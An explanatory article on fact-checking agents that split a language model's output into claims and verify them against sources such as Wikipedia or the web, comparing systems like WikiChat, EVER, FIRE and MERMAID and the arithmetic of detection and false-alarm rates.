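# Fact-checking agents that verify a language model's claims against reference sources

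## How a claim is checked against a reference source

A fact-checking agent is a language model that takes text written by another model, splits it into statements, looks each one up in a reference source, and passes, flags, corrects or deletes it. The model that wrote the text is the generator, and the model that compares the text with the source is the checker. The reference source is whatever text the checker treats as authoritative, such as Wikipedia, a database, a list of trusted sites or the open web.

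Checkers exist because language models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, so readers can't tell them apart by the wording. Researchers call a false or unfounded statement presented as fact a hallucination. Newer models still make mistakes on easy material. In December 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind exam that tests whether models get easy questions right every time. Harder material produces far more errors. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in 950 multi-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and coding. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time and since superseded, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and more than 30% with it.

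In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant passages, for example through web search, and gives them to the generator before it writes. The generator then doesn't have to rely only on its parametric memory, meaning what it can state from training alone. But the method doesn't compare the finished text with the passages, so errors can remain if the generator misreads a passage, merges two of them or adds a detail from memory. One AI-written search answer falsely stated that the United States had had one Muslim president, Barack Obama, after the system retrieved a book chapter title that posed the idea as a question. Fact-checking examines the finished text, and a system can use it together with retrieval-augmented generation.

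### From people's claims to models' claims

The basic task is older than chatbots. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) provides 185,445 short claims for testing software that checks statements against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote single-fact claims from sentences in the opening sections of popular pages, then altered the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one person or place for another. Other annotators, who did not know the original sentence, labelled each claim supported, refuted or "not enough info", and for the first two labels they marked the sentences that justified their choice. Choosing the evidence sentences was the hardest part for the team's own best program, which returned the right label with the right evidence for 31.87% of claims. When the evidence was not scored, it got 50.91% of labels right, where guessing would get about a third.

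People wrote all of these claims, as well as those used in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which opened the problem to competing teams. *TRUE* (2022) used the dataset to test automatic measures of whether a text agrees with its source. Researchers then began checking text written by chatbots. For *Self-Checker* (2023), Li, Peng and colleagues collected 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat and split them into 3,840 claims, nearly ten per answer. The answers averaged 391.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 7.3 for a FEVER claim. Because a chatbot's answer, unlike a FEVER claim, contains more than one fact, splitting became a separate step in procedures such as FActScore, which checks against Wikipedia, and SAFE, which uses Google Search.

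### The procedure on a worked example

Suppose a generator writes this about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the checker has an encyclopedia as its reference source:

> Vannevar Bush headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. He was born in Chelsea, Massachusetts, and as a boy he kept a daily record of the weather.

The wartime post is correct. The birthplace is a planted error: Bush was born in Everett, Massachusetts, and the family moved to Chelsea in 1892, when he was a small child. The weather record is an invention for this example, and the encyclopedia's article on Bush contains nothing about it. A checker that works properly handles the passage like this:

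| Claim | Search query | What the search finds | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. | Vannevar Bush wartime office | He headed the office, which ran almost all US military research in the war | Supported | Pass |
| Vannevar Bush was born in Chelsea, Massachusetts. | Vannevar Bush birthplace | Birth in Everett, Massachusetts, in 1890; move to Chelsea in 1892 | Refuted | Revise to "Everett" |
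| As a boy, Vannevar Bush kept a daily record of the weather. | Vannevar Bush childhood weather record | His parents, two sisters and high school; nothing on weather | Insufficient evidence | Flag or delete |

Splitting a text into claims is called decomposition. Here, two sentences became three claims because the second sentence contains one statement that is false and one whose truth is unknown, and each needs its own verdict. "Vannevar Bush" replaced "He" so that each claim makes sense alone. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a checker that compares answers with the passages the generator received. It also requires each claim to keep its negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". The model that splits the answers never sees the passages, so that they cannot influence how it words the claims.

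Splitting a sentence into separate claims can easily lose a qualifier. *Build your own content fact checker with gpt-oss-120B, Cerebras, and Parallel* (Gao, 2026), a tutorial with working code, uses the example of a sentence about an unemployment figure for March 2024 and a merger announced "the same week". The extracted merger claim has no date, so a checker would pass it even if the merger had happened a year earlier. Splitting can also produce claims that nobody could look up. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that a method designed for biographies often did this when researchers applied it to general requests. Later methods instruct the model to extract only statements that an outside source could confirm or refute.

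Designers disagree about how much of the claim to include in the search query. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) send the original claim to Google and start from the title and snippet of the top result. In *LLMpedia*, an audit of encyclopedia articles written by models, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) search with only the subject's name, so that the article's wording cannot bias the search towards evidence that supports it. This presumably misses facts recorded only on pages about other subjects. Both approaches can fail when the claim lacks the word needed to find the evidence. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which is refuted by a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island. A search on Fiji's islands would be unlikely to find that sentence.

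Retrieval returns passages, and the checker picks out the sentences that bear on the claim. Limits on the amount of text affect which evidence the checker can use. Li and colleagues use at most three passages per claim. Gao's code fetches six results but cuts the combined evidence off at 8,000 characters. A single result can be that long, so a long first result can exclude the other five.

The checker then compares the claim with the evidence. A person has only one birthplace, so evidence that gives "Everett" contradicts a claim that gives "Chelsea", even if the word Chelsea appears nearby in the same article and a checker that only matched words would count that as support. But many differences are not contradictions. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" when the evidence calls her a Colombian singer, because people can hold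 two citizenships. A checker can also mistake partial support for full support. Li and colleagues describe a claim that two brothers from Pakistan released the Brain computer virus on 19 January 1986. The evidence named the brothers and the year but not the day, yet Li and colleagues' checker, which ran on a GPT-3.5 model, labelled the claim supported.

The verdict depends on the labels available. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses two, supported and not supported, so Bush's wrong birthplace and his unrecorded hobby both count as not supported. Li and colleagues use four labels, one of them for partial support. Rules for conflicting evidence vary too. If one sentence supports a claim and another contradicts it, Li and colleagues count the claim as refuted, while Gao's checker is supposed to return "uncertain". Two checkers can therefore interpret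 the same evidence in the same way and still report different totals.

The last step is choosing an action, which the verdict only partly determines. A supported claim passes, and a refuted one needs a correction, or deletion if the source offers no replacement. When the evidence is insufficient, someone has to decide which mistake would be worse. Deleting the weather record removes a true detail if young Bush did keep one, and leaving it in without a flag lets an invention through if he didn't. The right choice will differ between a medical leaflet and a pub quiz.

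Li and colleagues also tested the simpler approach of asking a model whether the Bing Chat answers were true, without a search. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on only 19.4% of answers, because it tended to judge any text true, compared with 63.4% when the same model followed the full procedure. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, since human annotators made the answer key by correcting the procedure's own output, and the model is long out of date. In a newer comparison of 16 models from seven families, Lin and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at giving verdicts on ready-made claims often differed markedly from how well it carried out the whole procedure.

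### Truth, support and citation

A verdict of "supported" is a statement about a claim and a text. People often read it as a statement about the world. Three questions need separate answers:

- Is the claim true?
- Does the reference source support it?
- Does the source cited for it support it?

A generator might cite a history of radar for the corrected sentence, "Bush was born in Everett, Massachusetts", when the book never mentions where he was born. Wikipedia's editors call this a failed verification. The claim is true and the encyclopedia supports it, so a checker that consults only the encyclopedia will pass the sentence despite the bad citation.

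An outdated reference source can also refute a claim that is true and supported by the source it cites. Suppose a minister resigned this morning, and a generator reports the resignation and cites the official announcement. An encyclopedia article last edited yesterday still lists the minister in office, so it refutes the claim. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation of their system, which has no step for filtering out old pages.

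To check a citation, the checker fetches and reads the document the generator named, so it doesn't need an open search. The automated judge in *HalluHard* does this by following each citation to the full text and extracting the contents of PDF files where necessary.

Some working systems use labels that don't separate whether a claim is true from whether the evidence supports it. Gao's checker returns "true" when the evidence supports a claim and "false" when the evidence contradicts it. In the tutorial's sample run, it labels the claim "Humans landed on Mars in 1969" false. The stated reason is that NASA flew uncrewed missions past Mars that year and landed people on the Moon, with no indication of a human landing on Mars. The claim is false, but the reason relies on a lack of evidence for a landing. By the standard that Thorne and colleagues applied to Shakira, the evidence as summarised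 would probably earn "not enough info". One of the two sources listed for the verdict is a post in a Facebook group, although the search instructions asked for authoritative sites.

*LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper to the audit by Saeed and Razniewski, warns that a claim labelled "insufficient" is not necessarily false and that one labelled "supported" may not stay true.

### Measures

Suppose a checker examines a text with N claims and finds s supported, r refuted and u with insufficient evidence, so that N = s + r + u. Saeed and Razniewski define four quantities from these counts:

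- precision = s / (s + r), the supported share of the claims that the source could settle
- true share = s / N
- false share = r / N
- unverifiable share = u / N

"True share" is the customary name, but the quantity measures support, and it inherits every gap and error in the reference source. Precision leaves the unsettled claims out altogether. That can make a text look much better than it is, as two invented texts of 40 claims each show:

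| | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient | Precision | True share | Unverifiable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on an obscure engineer | 18 | 2 | 20 | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| Text on a famous engineer | 32 | 6 | 2 | 84% | 80% | 5% |

The text on the obscure engineer has the higher precision of the two but a far lower true share, because the source could confirm fewer than half of its claims. Suppose a newly found archive settles all 20 open claims, supporting ten and refuting ten. The counts become 28 supported and 12 refuted, and precision drops from 90% to 70% even though the text hasn't changed. High precision with a large unverifiable share is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since the claims a source covers may be the easier ones to get right.

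To interpret an average over many texts, readers need to know whether it was computed per article or over all claims pooled together. Saeed and Razniewski compute each measure per article and then take the mean. If one article has one supported claim out of two and another has nine out of ten, that method gives a true share of 70%, while pooling all twelve claims gives 83%.

All of these figures rate the generator's text based on the checker's verdicts. Measuring the checker itself requires independent judgments of which claims are true, usually from humans. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of false claims that the checker flags. The false alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags. Suppose a text has 100 claims, of which 10 are false, and the checker flags 8 of the false ones and 9 of the 90 true ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 10%, but 9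 of its 17 flags are wrong.

The detection rate and the false alarm rate both depend on whether the checker flags claims with an insufficient verdict as well as refuted ones. In the Bush passage, the checker cannot tell from the encyclopedia whether the boy really kept a weather record. If he did, the birthplace is the only false claim. A checker that flags only refuted claims then has a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms, while one that also flags insufficient claims raises a false alarm on one of the two true claims, a rate of 50%. If the weather record is a fabrication, flagging only refuted claims catches one of the two false claims, and flagging both kinds catches both with no false alarms.

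## Ways of connecting the checker to the model it checks

A checker can run before the reader sees the answer, while the generator is writing it, or after it has been displayed. The timing affects how long the reader waits and what the checker can still fix. If the check runs before display, the system can delete or rewrite anything, but the reader sees nothing until the check finishes. A checker that runs during writing can also stop the generator from basing later sentences on a mistake. After display, the checker can add a warning or a correction, but the reader may already have believed the mistake or passed it on.

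To compare the delays, suppose an answer has six sentences, each sentence takes one second to write and two seconds to check, and the system can check several at once. In the last column, the second sentence is wrong and the later ones depend on it, so the generator must rewrite five sentences.

| Schedule | First text on screen | Complete, no errors | Complete, second sentence wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
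| No check | 1 s | 6 s | 6 s, error remains |
| Check the whole answer, then show it | 8 s | 8 s | 15 s |
| Check each sentence before writing the next | 3 s | 18 s | 21 s |
| Check each sentence while writing the next, and hold it back until it passes | 3 s | 8 s | 11 s |
| Show the answer, then check it | 1 s | 6 s | Warning at 8 s, new version at 15 s |

Checking while the generator writes gives the shortest waits of the schedules that protect the reader, but it needs hardware for two models at once. By the time the check finds the error, the generator has also written two more sentences, which the system must throw away. The comparison depends heavily on the check taking two seconds. If it took a twentieth of a second, the schedules would barely differ, and if it took a minute, few people would wait for it. Check times in working systems cover that whole range.

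### Before display: WikiChat and its successors

Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *WikiChat*, built a chatbot that checks its own draft against the English Wikipedia before it replies. It also retrieves passages for the user's question, so it combines checking with retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a user asks about Vannevar Bush's childhood. The chatbot goes through seven stages:

1. The model writes a search query and notes whether the question calls for recent information, information from a particular year, or neither. A search program returns three Wikipedia passages.
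2. The model reduces the passages to bullet points and drops whatever is irrelevant. For Bush, the points would include his birth in Everett and the move to Chelsea.
3. Separately, the model answers the user from memory. It might write that Bush was born in Chelsea and kept a daily weather record.
4. The model splits this answer into self-contained claims, turning phrases such as "last year" into dates.
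5. The search program fetches two passages for each claim, and the model gives its verdict. Only supported claims survive, so the birthplace and the weather record both go.
6. The model drafts a reply from the bullet points and the surviving claims.
7. The model scores the draft for relevance, naturalness, repetition and correct use of time, then rewrites it.

If the first five stages produce nothing useful, WikiChat tells the user that it isn't sure. It deletes refuted claims rather than correcting them, so the right information reaches the user only if the first two stages found it. No stage checks the final wording, so the last two could introduce a new error.

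To test the chatbot, Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4 play a curious user who had seen only the title and first sentence of a Wikipedia article. Each chatbot held 60 conversations of five replies each. Twenty were on widely read topics such as Gmail, 20 on obscure topics whose articles had fewer than 1,000 views, and 20 on the most edited articles of early 2023, which were too recent for the models' training data. GPT-4 split the replies into claims. Crowdworkers then judged whether Wikipedia passages supported each of 5,974 claims, with three judgments per claim. When the workers found too little evidence, the researchers searched the rest of Wikipedia.

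| Share of claims that Wikipedia supported | Much-read topics | Obscure topics | Recent topics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChat using GPT-4 | 98.8% | 94.6% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4 alone | 94.9% | 56.0% | 47.5% | 66.1% |
| WikiChat using GPT-3.5 | 97.1% | 82.2% | 88.2% | 89.2% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 91.9% | 50.0% | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| WikiChat using a small LLaMA model | 95.2% | 87.1% | 90.9% | 91.1% |
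| The small LLaMA model alone | 83.9% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 40.9% |
| Atlas, an older system that answers from retrieved passages | 90.6% | 86.5% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

The 97.3% measures agreement with Wikipedia, the same source that WikiChat consulted, rather than truth. The gap between WikiChat and GPT-4 also cannot be credited to checking alone, because GPT-4 had to answer from memory while WikiChat could search. Only 27% of the claims in WikiChat's final replies came from the model's checked draft, and the rest came from the retrieved passages. Still, the check rejected about a third of the drafted claims across the three versions, and a larger share on obscure and recent topics.

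Forty people then chatted about a recent topic of their choice, each with either WikiChat or GPT-4, without knowing which. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's, but the average ratings were 3.8 and 3.4 out of 5. Some participants praised conversations in which GPT-4 had told them several plausible falsehoods. Six WikiChat users complained that it didn't answer some requests directly; Wikipedia didn't contain the information they wanted.

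Five WikiChat users complained about the wait. A reply took 26.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 for plain GPT-4. Searching Wikipedia took only about 0.2 of the 26.6 seconds, and the rest was spent waiting for the model. Each claim cost 19.6 cents, or about 71 cents for a typical reply of 3.6 claims. Semnani and colleagues then trained the small LLaMA model on records of the GPT-4 version at work, which cut the wait to 7.6 seconds but lowered accuracy to 91.1%.

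These results date from 2023. Chatbots can now search the web themselves, so a model answering from memory is no longer the natural comparison. Checking has also become much cheaper. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, November 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and compared them with the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines. GPT-5.4 rewrote refuted claims, and the smaller model split and checked the new answer, with up to three rewrites per answer and an average of 1.3 rounds. A checked answer cost about 1.7 cents, although the experiment saved some money by reusing each first draft to test four ways of searching the guidelines.

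Unlike WikiChat, this pipeline checks its rewritten text and tries to replace what is wrong. However, rewriting can introduce new errors. Masimov and colleagues reviewed all 606 first-round refutations by hand and found that only 45% to 51% of the refuted claims were real hallucinations, depending on the search method (they tested four). When the checker refutes a correct claim, the rewriting model has to change something that was right. It may weaken the claim until the checker no longer refutes it, or make it false. The final answers contained 49 real errors that the checker still flagged, 17 of which were introduced by correction. WikiChat's deletions are safer in this respect because deleting a true claim loses information but doesn't create an error.

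By the same count, only 32 of 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a real error. That count excludes false claims that the checker accepted. A physician who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five wrong. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they had drawn the sample and estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 across the experiment. The share of answers with at least one error was therefore probably well above 1.7%.

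### While the generator is writing

A language model bases each sentence on the ones before it, so an early mistake can lead to more. For example, a model that has wrongly given Bush's birthplace as Chelsea may go on to describe the family's house there in 1890. Researchers call this snowballing, and it is the main argument for checking claims before the text is finished.

*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) checks each sentence before the model writes the next. The model picks out the details that could be wrong, such as dates, jobs and places, and turns each into a yes-or-no question. It answers the questions from search results or its own memory. If the evidence contradicts a detail, the model corrects it. If there is no evidence, the model rewrites the whole sentence, as it did with a draft that said a gymnast grew up among travelling circus performers. The system then checks again. If a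 sentence in a long text still lacks evidence, the system labels it "not sure". For short questions, it can decline to answer.

Kang and colleagues compared EVER with methods that work on finished text, using biographies as the test. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and web search, an automatic measure rated 94.5% of EVER's facts as supported, against 74.3% for RARR, which searches for evidence and edits the finished answer. But EVER and RARR differ in how they question and rewrite the text, so timing may explain only part of the gap. With an older Llama model and no search, EVER scored 72.9%, against 71.4% for Chain-of-Verification, which makes a model question its own finished answer. If snowballing were the main source of error in these biographies, one would expect a larger gap there too.

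EVER's generator has to stop after every sentence. Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, avoid these stops with Streaming-VR, in which a second model checks each sentence while the first keeps writing. They estimate that early mistakes caused later ones in about 37.6% of answers. They report that the method is about 1.95 times as fast as checking and rewriting the finished answer, with similar quality. Their efficiency tables, however, count the tokens that rewriting produced, because their setup could not run the models at the same time. The token savings were about 40% on one set of questions and 32% on the other.

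Streaming-VR's checker is a small Mistral model that judges sentences without looking anything up. Ko and colleagues trained it on true sentences and on sentences that GPT-4o had deliberately made false. The rewriting model receives only the passages the generator already had, if any. This setup can make a strong generator's answers worse. When GPT-4o answered one set of questions from memory, checking lowered a combined score for accuracy and wording from 35.7 to 32.2. Checking the finished answer instead lowered it to 32.3, so the timing of the checks did not cause the drop. A checker that relies on its own parametric memory probably needs at least as much knowledge as the model it checks.

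A checker can also compare each reasoning step with evidence. *SAFE* (2026), which shares only its name with the older Google Search procedure, describes such a checker for questions that require several facts in sequence. For each step, the checker uses the supplied passages to return a label, an explanation of any error and advice on fixing it. The generator revises the step and continues from there. Catching an error early matters more in such a sequence than in a biography, where many sentences don't depend on one another.

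Two other systems avoid making the model wait for the checker, though neither checks general facts against an encyclopedia. In *interwhen* (2026), checks run in parallel with the model's reasoning and interrupt it only when they find a violation, so a text without violations takes no longer than usual. After a violation, the system discards everything written since the point of the check and resumes from there with feedback. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics, checking claims on ordinary processors while the graphics processors continue to run the language model.

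Interwhen makes one exception for agent actions that change something outside the conversation, such as a file. These actions wait for the check because the system cannot simply discard them afterwards. The same reasoning applies to text on a reader's screen. The system can discard hidden reasoning or text it is holding back, but deleting a sentence that has already appeared doesn't make the reader forget it.

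### After display, and the question of speed

Any checker that accepts a finished claim can run after the model's text has been shown to the reader. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) offers such a checker as a public web page. The user enters a claim, and a small model plans Google searches, summarises each useful article, combines the summaries, decides whether to search again and gives a verdict. The page shows each step as it finishes. The reader gets a report to inspect, but the text that contained the claim doesn't change.

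ClaimCheck uses Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. It was tested on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, and could use only web pages published before each claim. It chose the right label out of four for 76.4% of the claims. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%. The best earlier system in the test, which used a model with 70 billion parameters, scored 75.2%. A version of ClaimCheck with a model eight times as large scored 76.0% on a subset of 100 claims.

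The small model makes checking cheaper but not fast. Putta and colleagues report an average of 66 seconds per claim on a data-centre processor and 79 on the consumer card, although the full title of their paper includes the words "real-time". At 66 seconds each, the ten or so claims in a typical Bing Chat answer would take about 11 minutes to check one after another. Switching off the model's written reasoning saved only about five seconds, and on the 100-claim subset it cut accuracy from 75% to 54%. GPT-4o with OpenAI's own search tool took about one second per claim and scored 74.6%. Its accuracy is hard to compare because it could find later articles, including the fact-checks that supplied the answer key, but its time shows how much speed depends on the surrounding search system.

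Checks can be much faster when the system already has the relevant passages, because small checkers such as MiniCheck only judge whether a given passage supports a claim and don't need to search. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports times for two kinds of detector on one data-centre processor. One marks suspect words and took 53 or 81 milliseconds per sample, depending on its size. The other runs the text through a separate "observer" model and uses that model's internal activity to detect errors, which took 60 to 198 milliseconds. Running both at once on two processors took a third longer than the slower one was expected to take alone. Even so, such a detector could check text before the user sees it without a noticeable wait. It can only flag text, so another part of the system has to find the evidence and make any correction.

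### Deciding when to search

The simplest pipeline searches the same way for every claim, however easy the claim is. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the checker decide whether to search. The model gives a verdict if it is confident and otherwise writes a search query. It then reads the results and makes the same choice again. If it reaches a set limit, it must give a verdict on the evidence it has. The system also stops when successive queries or results become nearly identical, because models tend to repeat searches even when instructed not to.

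Xie and colleagues report that FIRE cut model costs by 7.6 times and search costs by 16.5 times. These are averages against older systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini and checking the same 559 claims:

| System | Model cost | Search cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | $1.49 | $3.67 | 2.34 hours |
| Factcheck-GPT | $1.28 | None listed | 4.09 hours |
| SAFE (the Google Search procedure) | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.25 hours |
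| FIRE | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.25 hours |

Compared with SAFE alone, the closest of the three to it in design, FIRE cuts model costs by a factor of about 3 and search costs by a factor of about 15. With the larger GPT-4o, these factors fall to about 2 and 5. FIRE took about eight seconds per claim with GPT-4o-mini, and SAFE took about 27.

FIRE saves money largely because it often doesn't search. On claims from Bing Chat answers, GPT-4o-mini gave most of its verdicts from memory. Those verdicts are a second model's opinion, with no reference source behind them. That may be good enough for well-known facts, but on a set of questions that needed rarer knowledge, FIRE with GPT-4o-mini caught 59% of the false claims, while SAFE caught 79%. Xie and colleagues also tried requiring at least one search per claim, but kept the version that can skip searching. On another set of claims, requiring a search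 raised the detection rate from 74% to 78%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 16% to 19% and nearly doubled search costs.

An agent like FIRE had mixed results in a later test, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026). The agent always starts with three passages and can ask for eight more, which it did for 25% of a sample of AVeriTeC claims and 31% of a sample of claims about the climate. It was more accurate than a single round of retrieval on the AVeriTeC claims (47.6% against 38.1%) but less accurate on the climate claims (56.4% against 60.0%). The samples were small, so the differences amount to six claims out of 63 and two out of 55. Giving the model the evidence that human annotators had selected raised accuracy much more, to 87.3% on the AVeriTeC claims and 70.9% on the climate claims.

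### Deciding where to search, and what to keep

Another way to reduce web searches is to check a database first. The program in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts with DBpedia, which stores facts from Wikipedia as short statements linking two items. For the claim about Bush's birthplace, the program would identify him, fetch the statements that mention him and keep the five most relevant. A statement linking Bush, "birth place" and Everett would be enough to check the claim. DBpedia has no such entry for the weather record, so the program would turn that claim into several Google queries and assess the best five snippets. In one configuration, about 23% of claims needed a web search.

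The best version reached an F1 score of 0.93 on 1,000 FEVER claims, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and wrong labels. Kolli and colleagues had excluded every claim labelled "not enough info", and including those claims lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 70.2%. They acknowledge that the system cannot properly handle claims for which no evidence exists, which is a serious weakness when checking text that may contain made-up claims. The database adds little accuracy. With GPT-4o mini making all the verdicts, web search alone scored 0.909, and web search combined with the database scored 0.917. The database's benefits are fewer web searches and evidence that a person can read at a glance.

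The system looks only at statements directly attached to the people or things in the claim, which may not be where linked data helps most. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), in comparisons with graphs built from text, ordinary passage retrieval does as well or better on questions that need one fact, but graphs help when an answer requires several connected facts. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a less rigid arrangement, in which an agent treats the database and the web as one environment and chooses its next search based on what it has found so far.

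Claims from one text usually concern the same few subjects, so a checker that starts afresh on each claim will fetch the same pages repeatedly. *MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the checker a memory that carries over from one claim to the next. One model identifies the people, things and relations in a claim. A second model receives any stored evidence about them and can take up to five steps, searching Wikipedia, Google or scientific papers as needed. It then saves the new evidence under the names of the subjects, so all three claims about Bush could draw on a single reading of his article.

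With GPT-5-mini, the memory cut the number of searches and other tool calls on five sets of claims from 1,840 to 948. Calls fell by 76% on claims from Bing Chat answers and by 26% on scientific claims, which had fewer subjects in common. Accuracy scores rose slightly on all five sets. When both systems used GPT-4o, MERMAID scored between 0.01 and 0.03 higher than FIRE on the three sets they shared. Cao and colleagues also found that a small LLaMA model, which had used the search tools poorly, improved from 0.54 to 0.65 when it relied on evidence GPT-5-mini had collected instead. Sharing evidence is risky because one outdated or mistaken page can affect every later claim about the same subject. The memory records when it stored each item, so a designer could set an expiry date.

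### Instructions from professional fact-checkers

Better instructions can also improve searching. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the published guidelines of the fact-checking department at Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, into short procedures for tasks such as judging a source, comparing independent reports and tracing a quotation. Their system, SkillCheck, adds these procedures to an existing fact-checking agent, DEFAME, which chooses which ones to read at each step.

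On 491 AVeriTeC claims, the procedures raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points across four models. With GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.8%. Giving the agent the original guidelines added only 0.4 points, perhaps because they mix practical steps with broad principles and advice meant for people. Most of the improvement came from using the procedures during the search. For instance, when a claim said that Donald Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States, the guided agent looked for official statements and found that state and local governments are mainly responsible for vaccination rules.

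The guidance can make a checker too strict. For the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in cities, the unguided agent accepted estimates of 53% to 54% as close enough, and its verdict matched the answer key. The guided agent looked for a statistic for the exact year, didn't find one and returned "not enough evidence". Reading the procedures also raised GPT-4o's cost per claim from 1.1 to 7.0 cents and its time from 43 to 51 seconds. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini with the procedures was more accurate than GPT-4o without them, at 0.4 cents per claim. It took 53 seconds, so the method is better suited to checking answers after they are displayed than to a chatbot that has to reply at once.

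### The designs side by side

Several of these systems take a ready-made claim and return a label, so a designer could use them at any of the three moments if the delay is acceptable. The table counts language model calls but not searches.

| Design | When it checks | Reference source | Model calls | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChat, Semnani and colleagues | Before display | Wikipedia | At least six per reply, plus one per drafted claim | Deletes unsupported claims and writes a new reply |
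| Cardiology pipeline, Masimov and colleagues | Before display | Medical guidelines | Two, plus one per checkable claim; more for each of up to three rewrites | Rewrites refuted claims |
| EVER, Kang and colleagues | During writing, with a stop after each sentence | Web search or the model's memory | Four or more per sentence | Corrects, rewrites, flags or declines to answer |
| Streaming-VR, Ko and colleagues | During writing, in parallel | None of its own | One check per sentence, plus rewrites | Rewrites the sentence |
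| ClaimCheck, Putta and colleagues | After display, at a reader's request | Web | Three, plus one per article; more if it searches again | Labels the claim and explains why |
| FIRE, Xie and colleagues | Any time after a claim exists | The model's memory, then the web | One, plus one after each search | Labels the claim |
| DBpedia hybrid, Kolli and colleagues | Any time after a claim exists | DBpedia, then the web | One for the database; more if that fails | Labels the claim and gives the evidence |
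| MERMAID, Cao and colleagues | Any time after a claim exists | Stored evidence, Wikipedia, the web and scientific papers | One, plus up to five steps | Labels the claim and stores the evidence |
| SkillCheck, Chen and colleagues | Any time after a claim exists | A fixed document collection or the web | Varies with the number of steps | Labels the claim and explains why |

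## What probability theory says a second model can add

How much a checker improves a text depends on three numbers: the share of the generator's claims that are false (e), the checker's detection rate (d) and its false alarm rate (f). Suppose the system deletes every claim that the checker flags. Out of all the claims the generator wrote, a share e(1 − d) are false and get through, and a share (1 − e)(1 − f) are true and survive. The error rate of the remaining text is therefore

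e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If the checker from the earlier example (d = 80%, f = 10%) reviews 1,000 claims with e = 10%, it flags 80 false claims and 90 true ones. Only 47% of the claims removed are therefore false. Removing all the flagged claims leaves 830, of which 20 are false, an error rate of about 2.4%, and makes the text 17% shorter.

Deletion lowers the error rate whenever d is larger than f. Within that range, the false alarm rate has little effect on the error rate that remains. The remaining error rate would be 2.2% with no false alarms and 4.3% with a false alarm rate of 50%, although in the second case the checker would have deleted half of the true claims. An error rate measured after checking is therefore almost no guide to how many true claims the checker deleted.

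If the system corrects false claims instead of deleting them, the text keeps its length and the error rate has to be calculated differently. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) includes the probability that a correction succeeds in its formula. If the checker is the same and half the corrections succeed, the error rate falls only from 10% to 6%. The formula assumes that corrections never introduce new errors, but they did in the cardiology pipeline that Masimov and colleagues tested.

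### Better generators and false alarms

Now suppose a better generator makes a tenth as many errors, and the checker stays the same:

| Per 1,000 claims | 10% false | 1% false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 80 | 8 |
| True claims flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flagged claims that are false | 47% | 7.5% |
| Share of text removed | 17% | 10.7% |
| Error rate after removal | 2.4% | 0.2% |

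The error rate still falls to less than a quarter of what it was. But the system now deletes about twelve true claims for each false one, up from about one. False alarms are true claims flagged by mistake, and a better generator writes more true claims. The false alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to 0.9% for 47% of flags to be right again.

Statisticians call neglect of this effect the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson described it in 2000 for software that detects computer break-ins, which are rare compared with ordinary activity. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still had no clear idea how low the false alarm rate needed to be.

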